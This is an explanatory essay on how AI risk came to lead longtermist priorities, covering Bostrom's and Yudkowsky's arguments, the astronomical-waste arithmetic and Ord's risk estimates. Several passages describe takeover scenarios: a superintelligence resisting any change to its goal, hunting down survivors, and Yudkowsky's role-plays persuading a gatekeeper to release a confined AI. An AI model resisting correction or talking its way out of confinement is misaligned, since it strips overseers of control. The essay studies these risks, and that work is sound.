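# How AI Risk Came to Dominate Longtermist Priorities

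## What does it mean to say that AI dominates longtermist priorities?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists, many of them in or near a movement called effective altruism, could have prioritised deflecting asteroids, preventing pandemics, slowing climate change, reforming institutions or saving money for later generations to spend. Over about two decades, they came to put the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could end human civilisation or permanently worsen its course ahead of all these. The clearest sign is that AI risk has ranked first since 2016 on the problem list kept by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025).

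The definition of longtermism does not mention AI. The longtermist case for prioritizing AI depends on further claims, some moral and some about technology, and a person can accept the moral claims but doubt the ones about technology.

### Longtermism in three steps

The usual argument is that future people count, that there may be very many of them, and that people alive today can affect their prospects.

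The claim that future people count is the easiest part to accept. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd imagines someone leaving broken glass in a forest, where a child later cuts a foot. Leaving the glass would be no less careless if the child came along a hundred years later. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, the philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare saving one person from torture ten years from now with saving two people from it a hundred years from now. They think it clear that one should save the two. Someone who discounted suffering by even 1% per year would have to save the one.

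The claim about numbers rests on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Greaves and colleagues treat population the same way. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. They suppose ten billion people in each century and only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the whole time:

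$$0.001 \times 10^{7}\ \text{centuries} \times 10^{10}\ \text{people per century} = 10^{14}\ \text{people}$$

That is 100 trillion expected future people, more than 10,000 for everyone now alive. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, William MacAskill reached a much lower figure, about 1,000 future people for each living one, by assuming that humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. Either number makes the future far larger than the present, so the argument does not depend on which is used. The 0.1% is less well supported than the multiplication suggests. Greaves and colleagues defend it by saying that it would be hubris to be more than 99.9% sure of failure, which is an argument for modesty and gives little evidence about how likely survival is.

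Most doubts concern the last step. The effects of most actions become impossible to trace within decades, so it is unclear how anyone could improve the year 3000. Greaves and colleagues answer with the analogy of a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a putting green. Nobody can predict where the ball will be in a minute while it is rolling, but once it drops into a hole, it stays there. Human extinction is persistent in the same way, and so is survival, though less so. People who change the probability of extinction can therefore expect to affect the far future, even if they cannot foresee any of its details.

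Someone who accepts all this may still regard the long run as one important concern among several. *Strong* longtermism is the bolder claim that, in many situations, an action's most important feature is its effect on the long-run future. Greaves and colleagues treat the long run as starting a hundred years from now.

Their calculations show what makes the bolder claim persuasive. They borrow an estimate by the researcher Jason Matheny that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system could halve this century's risk of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. One two-millionth of 100 trillion people is 50 million, so the system would be expected to save lives at $400 each. For AI, they suppose that £1 billion of grants could reduce the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 0.001%. A gift of £10,000 would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with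 roughly four if it went to the best charities that help people now. Matheny at least tried to estimate the asteroid risk, but the 0.001% for AI is only an assumption, and the number of lives saved is proportional to it.

### Extinction and the people who would never exist

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. To show why such risks might deserve special attention, Todd compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. For someone who counts only the present generation, the second war is about 1% worse, because it adds some 80 million deaths to nearly eight billion. For someone who also counts future generations, it is far worse, because nobody remains to have descendants.

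If the surviving 1% and their descendants never rebuilt civilisation, that war too would be an existential catastrophe, even though humanity had not gone extinct.

How much worse the total war is also depends on a dispute in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist, so a couple who have a child with a happy life add something good to the world. On a *person-affecting view*, actions matter for how they affect particular people, so nobody has lost anything if the couple decide against the child. Greaves and colleagues sum up this view as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

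In Todd's comparison of the wars, the total view gives full weight to the trillions of people who would never be born. A person-affecting view gives them no weight, so the difference between the wars shrinks back towards the 80 million. Greaves and colleagues concede that the longtermist case against extinction largely fails for someone with person-affecting views, but they argue that the case for working on AI survives. AI systems may come to make important decisions for individuals and governments, and they may last indefinitely because their code can move from one machine to the next. If people are going to exist in any event, it matters to them whether the systems with power over them have good values, and there is no similar argument for working on asteroids.

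### Effective altruism and its organisations

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates the name to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose it while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Its members compare problems by three tests: scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how little others attend to it) and solvability (how much progress extra work would bring). Todd applies these tests to poverty in his account of where he started. About 40 million Americans live in relative poverty, while 800 million people worldwide live in extreme poverty, so global poverty is the larger problem. It is also more neglected, since the United States spends $1.7 trillion a year on welfare and all countries together give less than $200 billion in development aid. As for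 solvability, some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, whereas many US government agencies will pay over $1 million to save a life.

These tests measure what one more worker or dollar would achieve, not the total size of a threat, so a problem can fall in rank simply because other people take it up. Staff at 80,000 Hours admit that they would have to rank their top problems lower if working on them were common sense. Ranking AI first therefore does not mean that AI is the most likely disaster or that everyone should drop everything else.

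Five organisations recur in the history, here in order of founding:

- The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, set out to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and in January 2013 announced its present name, MIRI (2013).
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 and which closed in April 2024, studied large questions about humanity's prospects.
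- GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, chiefly in global health.
- 80,000 Hours, which Todd and MacAskill launched in 2011, helps people find careers that tackle the most pressing problems.
- Open Philanthropy began, as GiveWell (2017) explains, as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz; it became independent in 2017, took the name Coefficient Giving (2025) in November 2025, and has directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

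The one devoted to AI is the oldest of the five. Anthis, in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, describes the movement as a merger, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four earlier communities. Of those it lists, the Singularity Institute, with its associated forum LessWrong, was founded first. Organised worry about AI is thus about a decade older than the name "effective altruism", and older still than the word "longtermism", which MacAskill proposed in October 2017.

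AI was an early concern in the circles from which 80,000 Hours learned. Todd's story can leave the opposite impression, because he and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours began with global health, went on to factory farming, and only then arrived at future generations and AI. His story is accurate for that group, but he also credits researchers at FHI with introducing the group to the implications of caring about future generations.

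### Three senses of "dominate"

AI might dominate longtermist priorities by being central to the arguments, coming first in published rankings, or receiving the most funding. These three things happened at different times, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another.

Only the Singularity Institute put AI at the centre of its arguments from the beginning. Bostrom's founding papers on existential risk and the value of the far future date from 2002 and 2003, before FHI existed, but FHI was slow to specialise in AI. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that its members discussed existential risk from AI "for many years" without making it a core part of their research. Their first major project, from 2006 to 2008, concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Yudkowsky spoke at their 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, but AI was one topic among several.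 FHI's focus shifted towards AI around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk the year before, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, but FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, which fits his dating.

Effective altruists as a whole were still mostly occupied with other things. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, listed the movement's focus areas in *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, in rough order of size and visibility: poverty reduction, building the movement itself, the far future, and animal suffering. AI was only part of the far-future work, alongside other existential risks. Muehlhauser had good reason to promote his own cause, so his placing the far future third is fairly good evidence that AI did not yet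 dominate.

The rankings changed in 2016, when 80,000 Hours put AI at the top. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that, on that year's baseline assumptions, AI risk came out over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, the lowest-rated area. This was before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism", though the idea behind it was already in circulation.

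Later rankings need to be read more carefully than the 2016 one. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Its staff no longer actively investigate problems unrelated to advanced AI, and it acknowledges that its views on them will rest mainly on past research and are unlikely to stay current. AI's position above factory farming or malaria on a recent list therefore rests partly on comparing new research with old research.

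Funding for AI risk followed the declarations that it was a priority, so for a time AI could be a funder's top priority without being its biggest expense. In 2016, Open Philanthropy announced that it would make AI risk a major priority and that it was placing a larger "bet" on AI that year than on its other focus areas. It added that the bet was "not necessarily in terms of funding", because its staff were not sure they would find very large grants to make.

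AI's share of spending also depends on which total is used. AI can take the largest share of longtermist money while the same donors give heavily to causes unrelated to the far future. For example, GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for 2026 to fund opportunities that GiveWell recommends.

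## How did Yudkowsky and Bostrom tie superintelligence to the whole future?

The case for making AI a top longtermist priority depended on two arguments, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and Nick Bostrom made between 1996 and 2008, sometimes in reply to each other. The first was that a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, might use its power for ends that nobody would endorse. The second was that the future it could ruin was worth more than nearly everything people care about today.

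Yudkowsky and Bostrom had forerunners. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good warned that machines able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" ending in utopia or extermination (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012). The novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human minds to change the world as much as the rise of humanity had.

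### Yudkowsky's early haste

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence to come sooner. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message, he describes finding Vinge's *True Names* in a library and reading that history would reach "a kind of singularity" beyond which nobody could foresee anything. He writes that he knew at once how he would spend his life. In November 1996, aged 17, he published an essay on the subject. In *Sites*, the notice announcing it, Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

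He had an argument for this, which he set out and took apart years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that life has no meaning. In that case every outcome has the same value $c$, whatever anyone does. The expected value of an action $a$ is then

$$EV(a) = p\,c + (1-p)\,U(a)$$

where $U(a)$ is the action's value if life does have a meaning. The term $p\,c$ is the same for every action, so it makes no difference to the choice, and people may as well act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to work out what that meaning is, so they should build something clever enough to find out. Anyone who objected that the machine might exterminate humanity was saying either that extermination was right, or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong either.

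The algebra holds, but the argument also assumes that any mind that works out what is right will feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky did not notice this assumption at the time, but Bostrom did. In a December 1998 mailing-list exchange, preserved in a reply by Yudkowsky (1998), Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and said he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He argued that a superintelligence might recognise what is good and lack the motive to act on it, so its makers should build in strong moral drives, preferably ones that put great value on human survival.

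Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought that an AI should look for correct moral answers rather than obey a list of its programmers' guesses, and that it would be immoral to make sure the AI was kind to humans. One of his reasons was that a programmer who told an AI to preserve humans, but defined "human" too rigidly, might condemn people to live for ever while forbidding them any change, even relief from boredom. In 1998 Yudkowsky took the difficulty of writing values down as a reason not to try. The later case for worrying about AI depends both on his point that people who try to write down good values may get them badly wrong and on Bostrom's point that intelligence does not bring good values with it.

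In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) was already concerned with extinction, but he saw AI as the way to prevent it. He defined failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought the most likely cause was weapons built with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. To prevent this, he proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. He wanted it built by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would exist before the weapons did.

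The plan also called for a non-profit organisation to pay for the work, which was founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The institute started as a project to build a superintelligence. Until 2006, its stated purpose in tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### Intelligence without morality

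Yudkowsky's use of the word "Friendly" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) shows that he had begun to shift. He applied it to AI systems that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He told designers to assume that such a system might quickly improve far beyond the human level, and that nobody could then restrain it by force, so its goals would be the only protection. In his view, success and failure could both have arbitrarily large consequences, which would grow the farther ahead one looked.

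That passage ties AI to the whole future, and Yudkowsky published it before Bostrom's papers on the subject. But he did not try to estimate how much was at stake, or argue that people who might never be born should count. He still regarded Friendliness mostly as a precaution. He later said that he had thought it sensible to choose a design that would be Friendly over one whose Friendliness was unknown, but had not been convinced that a superintelligence could fill space with something worthless.

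Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (September 2008) that a science-fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. In the plot, a physical effect forced events towards a particular outcome with no mind involved. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the imaginary effect gave him a third example. He saw that all three were *optimization processes*, which push the future into a narrow range of the possible futures.

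An AI of this kind would need a model linking its possible actions to their outcomes, and a rule for ranking those outcomes. The model provides what people call intelligence, and it works equally well with any ranking. A better model makes the AI better at reaching its top-ranked outcome but gives it no reason to prefer a different one. When Yudkowsky re-examined the AI he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

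*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also from September 2008, dates this realisation to late 2002. Yudkowsky admits he is unsure of the order of events and even the year, and Timelines allows for anything from 2000 to 2003. Neither of his two essays mentions Bostrom's 1998 objection. Bostrom was right several years earlier, but that does not show that he persuaded Yudkowsky.

As a result, Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to write an AI. Other developers told him that if careful people slowed down, careless ones would build one first. He had once said the same, but he now thought this missed the point, because even the best of the competing projects could kill everyone if its design was not good enough. In 2003 the institute cancelled a programming language it had been developing for writing an AI. It was slower to change its official purpose, adding the word "safe" in 2007 and the aim of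 improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology in 2010.

### Superintelligence in Bostrom's catalogue

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), meanwhile, lists superintelligence as one of many ways humanity might lose its future. It sorts these disasters into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. "Crunches" leave people alive but permanently unable to develop much further. In "shrieks", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable, and in "whimpers" it gradually loses the things people value.

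He lists the bangs in rough order of probability:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity is unknowingly living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease

Six more follow, ending with runaway global warming. Bostrom meant the order as a starting point for discussion, but it is still evidence that the philosopher who did most to define existential risk did not put AI first in 2002. AI appears again among the shrieks, where a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out the mistaken goals its makers gave it, so Bostrom also feared outcomes from AI other than extinction. He thought it extremely unlikely that a population of machines with roughly human abilities would exterminate people in a conventional war of the kind depicted in popular fiction.

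To explain the bang, Bostrom imagines someone asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. For further analysis he refers the reader to a draft of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, and his paper clearly draws on Yudkowsky's work. The finished version of *Creating Friendly AI* discusses an AI that converts the solar system into computing material to solve a famous mathematical problem, the Riemann Hypothesis. Bostrom describes the error as promoting a subgoal to a "supergoal", and Yudkowsky's table of contents includes a failure called "Subgoal Stomp". Bostrom also thanks Brian Atkins, one of the Singularity Institute's founders, for comments. Bostrom gave an early version of his paper as a talk in April 2001, the month Yudkowsky released the draft, so the example may already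 have been in circulation. The citation still shows that Bostrom was reading Yudkowsky closely.

Bostrom gave no probability for an AI catastrophe in the paper. For all existential risks together, he offered what he called a subjective opinion that any figure below 25% would be misguided. He argued that people cannot handle such risks by trial and error, because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens. He also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

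In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom explained why superintelligence was unlike the other entries. It might be the last invention people need to make, because it would be better than they are at inventing everything else. The step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days instead of years. The first superintelligence could then have no rivals and could prevent anyone from interfering with its top goal.

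A superintelligence could have any goal. Bostrom's example is one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. Even a well-meaning team could produce such a system through a large design mistake.

The system would resist because it would judge every option, including changing its goal, by the goal it already had. If that goal changed, it would make fewer paperclips. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. This is why Bostrom puts so much weight on initial motivations, and it gives AI the persistence that longtermists look for. If Bostrom is right, switching on a superintelligence with a fixed goal drops the golf ball in Greaves and colleagues' analogy into a hole, and the programmers have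 some say over which one.

Bostrom limited the argument to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. It does not apply to humans, who have many competing drives. He saw this as a reason to build superintelligence with an explicit goal. The argument also does not establish how an AI with human-like motives would behave.

Here too Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky, citing him on what "friendliness" means and on whether people could keep a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer. On confinement, Bostrom mentions "preliminary experimental evidence". In two sessions in 2002, Yudkowsky had played a confined AI and persuaded the person acting as gatekeeper to release it. These role-plays show that some people can be persuaded, but they are very weak evidence of what a real AI could do against trained guards.

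### The price of delay

In another 2003 paper, Bostrom considered how bad it would be to lose the future and made what people now call the astronomical waste argument. He began with the energy that stars are pouring into empty space and asked how many lives it could support.

His region is the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes it to contain about $10^{13}$ stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star's power might perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$. If a computer that reproduces the workings of a brain also has that brain's experiences, the number of minds that could exist at once is

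$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{stars} \times 10^{42}\ \text{operations per second per star}}{10^{17}\ \text{operations per second per mind}} = 10^{38}\ \text{minds}$$

If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay in settling the supercluster means $10^{38}$ fewer lives. A century has about $3 \times 10^{9}$ seconds, so the loss is about $3 \times 10^{28}$ lives per second, which Bostrom gives as about $10^{29}$.

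Many readers will doubt that a computer could have experiences, so Bostrom also makes an estimate for biological humans. If an average star could support $10^{10}$ people, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$. Dividing that by the number of seconds in a century gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay. Both estimates assume that people or their descendants can settle other stars, and the larger one needs technology that nobody has built. Bostrom says the exact numbers do not matter as long as they are huge.

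Bostrom concludes that humanity should not develop technology as fast as possible, because he compares the loss from delay with the risk of never getting there. If delay were the only concern, the loss of trillions of lives each second would seem to support the young Yudkowsky's case for speed.

Let $P$ be the probability that civilisation survives to settle the stars, $T$ the number of years for which it could then flourish, and $v$ the value of each of those years. A delay of $d$ years leaves an expected value of $P \times v \times (T-d)$, so the delay costs $P \times v \times d$. Raising the probability of survival by an amount $\Delta P$ gains $\Delta P \times v \times T$. The gain and the cost are equal when

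$$d = \frac{\Delta P}{P}\,T$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. With $T$ at only one billion years and $\Delta P$ at 0.01, $d$ is 10 million years if survival was already almost certain, and longer if it was not. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. A more realistic delay of ten years is worth accepting if it improves the chance of survival by as little as one in a hundred million.

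Because the value $v$ has dropped out of the formula, the comparison between safety and speed depends only on how long the future could last, not on the trillions of lives per second. That figure matters when someone compares existential risk with poverty or disease, because then the size of the future has to outweigh a definite number of people who need help now.

The result also depends on valuing a life in the distant future as much as a life today. If people discounted the future at a constant 1% per year, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about one year rather than 10 million. Bostrom thinks the argument can allow for some discounting, but a constant annual rate of that size would remove nearly all of its force.

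Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who accept the total view and don't discount future welfare should make reducing existential risk their priorities "number one, two, three and four." He reaches a different, less one-sided answer for utilitarians with person-affecting views.

Bostrom's main argument does not depend on AI. It would be just as strong if asteroids and plagues were the only dangers, and a reader could accept every step and still give all their money to asteroid detection. Connecting the argument to AI requires two other papers: the 2002 paper, which lists superintelligence among the ways of losing everything, and *Ethical Issues*, which explains why a mistake about a superintelligence's goals might be permanent. All three together do not show that AI is the most probable existential risk, or the one that extra money would reduce most.

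### Working together

In 2005, Yudkowsky wrote a chapter that put the case about AI itself to an academic audience. It appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Much of the chapter describes how people fool themselves about AI. They imagine a human mind inside the machine, or they infer what a superintelligence would do from what it could do. Yudkowsky mocks the second mistake with the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future must be full of giant cheesecakes. Being able to do something does not give a superintelligence a reason to do it, so a prediction about its behavior has to begin with its goals.

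He then describes two ways to get the goals wrong. In a *technical failure*, the AI does not do what its programmers intended. He tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well, but somebody then noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

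In a *philosophical failure*, the system does what the programmers meant, but they meant the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagines people who program an AI to bring about communism, or libertarianism, because they are sure it will make everyone better off. Their choice combines a value, that people should be better off, with a factual belief about what a political system does. An AI can correct a factual belief as evidence comes in, but not if its makers have written the belief into its goal. The lesson is to give the AI the underlying value and let it work out the means. This partly answers his 1998 worry about programmers writing down the wrong rules, but it doesn't explain how anyone would write down the value.

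Yudkowsky also argues in the chapter that there may be little time to correct mistakes. He compares an AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off, on average, slightly less than one more, but grows by itself once the average rises slightly above one. If intelligence works like this, AI could seem unimpressive for years and then improve very fast, so researchers would need to know how to make it Friendly before the need was obvious. An analogy cannot show that intelligence works this way, and the case for acting early is much weaker if progress is gradual enough for people to learn from failures.

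By this time the two men also had institutional ties. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* mentions a workshop where Bostrom's institute in Oxford brought Yudkowsky together with other thinkers who had been working separately. By 2011 they were writing together. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a draft chapter for a Cambridge handbook, discusses how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and whether AI systems might have moral status.

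## Why would AI outrank pandemics, nuclear war and climate change?

The size of the future is a reason to prevent anything that might destroy it, but it does not favour work on any one danger. Longtermists who put AI first gave four reasons for doing so. They judged AI more likely than other threats to cause a loss humanity could not recover from. They thought it could shape the whole future even if people survived. Far fewer people were working on it than on the other threats. And a safe superintelligence could reduce every other risk, which a vaccine or an arms treaty could not.

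### Disasters with and without survivors

Longtermists rank climate change and nuclear war lower than many people would, because they ask whether the survivors could rebuild. On climate, Todd relies on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body. Its worst scenarios involve about 6°C of warming and would still leave most of the Earth habitable. In the most pessimistic economic studies he mentions, warming cuts world output by 30%. If the economy otherwise grows by 2.5% a year, people in 75 years will be about six times as rich as today, and a 30% cut would leave them 4.2 times as rich. The calculation assumes that growth, so it cannot rule out the possibility that warming stops growth altogether.

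The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) compares the main existential risks, gives a similar answer for nuclear war. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said he had not rated it higher partly because nobody knew of a scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

Engineered pandemics are harder to dismiss. Todd imagines someone releasing ten diseases at once, each as infectious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, with three months between infection and the first symptoms. Almost everyone would be infected before anyone fell ill. But a pandemic that killed 90% of people would still leave about 800 million alive. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might hunt down survivors because they could interfere with its plans, which a virus can't do. This is the main reason to think humanity would be less likely to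 recover from an AI catastrophe than from the others, and it applies only to AI that is extremely capable and has its own goals.

For each risk, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and in 2024 he said whether he thought the risk had risen or fallen.

| Risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
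| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 | no new figure |

AI accounts for more than half of the total existential risk in Toby Ord's estimates. These are his best guesses, and he did not calculate them with a formula. He writes in *The Precipice* that the numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude", a passage that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes. He usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. The threefold gap between AI and engineered pandemics is too small, given this rounding, to support much confidence that AI is riskier. The hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war is a much firmer part of his view.

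He gave no new numbers in 2024 because he thought none had changed much. Climate risk was down because emissions were running well below the worst scenario and the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk was up after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026.

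Ord weighed reassuring changes in AI against worrying ones. He had based his 1 in 10 estimate on the scenario Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, in which an AI agent pursues a goal against all opposition. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not agents by nature and which learn a great deal about human values from their training text. He thought the remaining difficulty was making them care about those values. But the largest technology companies had also begun to race each other. Ord expected that people would be able to turn language models into powerful agents, and companies have since done so, which weakens the reassurance that these models are not agents by nature.

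### What the forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected estimates from a larger group. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and they tried to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*.

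Both figures are well below Ord's 10%, though his also covers disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from. It means little that the superforecasters' 0.38% is almost four times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, because people who doubt that AI will end humanity may also doubt that nuclear war will.

By 2025, the organisers could score the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

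Over all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with the best short-run records were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest. These results don't show that the experts were right about extinction too.

The errors about AI bear mainly on one part of the risk estimate. The chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does arrive. Faster progress raises the first number but is little evidence about the second. It gives superforecasters more reason to worry if they were relaxed because advanced AI seemed remote, but little new reason if they expected people to keep control of it.

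### Changing the future without ending it

Some of the worst outcomes from AI would leave people alive. In 2003 Bostrom worried that the builders of a superintelligence might have it serve only themselves or whoever was paying them. He also described a "false utopia" that people might welcome at first but that would irreversibly deprive them of things essential to a good life.

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, later gave longtermists a way to compare such outcomes with extinction. Beckstead uses "trajectory" to mean the broad course of the future, including how rich and happy people are, what technology they have, and how well things are going overall. Some actions move the world along its trajectory faster. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done it later, so his work mainly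 brought electric light sooner. Other actions change the trajectory itself. The US Constitution, for example, could easily have been written differently, and it is now hard to change.

Preventing extinction is an extreme case of changing the trajectory. A lasting improvement in values or political institutions is a milder one, and Beckstead's arithmetic allows the two to be compared. He supposes a 1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, a further 1% chance that it survives for 100 trillion:

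$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 10^{14}\ \text{years} = 10^{10}\ \text{years}$$

Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 years to humanity's expected future. Making the entire future one millionth better would be worth just as much, so Beckstead rejects Bostrom's Maxipok rule. Preventing an existential disaster would be the bigger success, but a small permanent improvement might be much easier to bring about. *Beyond Existential Risk* extends this criticism, arguing among other things that different groups may divide the future's resources between them, which would allow many outcomes between success and disaster.

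Beckstead's thesis does not argue for AI in particular. He thought the best way to change the trajectory might be something as broad as improving education or government, and a nuclear war that people survived could change it too. AI has a stronger claim to priority than most dangers because its makers have some influence over the values that a superintelligence might then maintain for a very long time.

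### The value of an early dollar

Climate change is also less neglected than pandemics or AI risk. Todd puts all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year, of which philanthropists give $6–10 billion. Philanthropists spend about $1 billion on preventing pandemics, and total spending against the worst possible pandemics is probably under $10 billion. Very little work was being done on AI risk when longtermists first took it up. Even Bostrom's institute only began hiring technical AI safety researchers in about 2011.

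Early money can do more good because the cheapest opportunities are still available. But a problem may also be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, so an extra dollar achieves little. How neglected a problem is also changes over time. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and Ord describes how the field's budget collapsed when the foundation withdrew. Nuclear risk thus became more neglected while, in his view, it was growing. AI, by contrast, became less neglected. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Neglect has been a weaker reason for choosing AI since those events.

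### Which technology should come first?

Unlike the other dangers, AI might also help protect people from the rest. Bostrom made this argument in 2003 about nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. He assumed that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks at some point. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence, whereas if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect them from nanotechnology.

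Let $s$ be the probability that superintelligence ends in catastrophe and $n$ the probability that nanotechnology does. The chances of coming through are

$$\text{superintelligence first: } 1-s \qquad\qquad \text{nanotechnology first: } (1-n)(1-s)$$

The chance on the left is higher as long as nanotechnology carries some risk and superintelligence has some chance of going well. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

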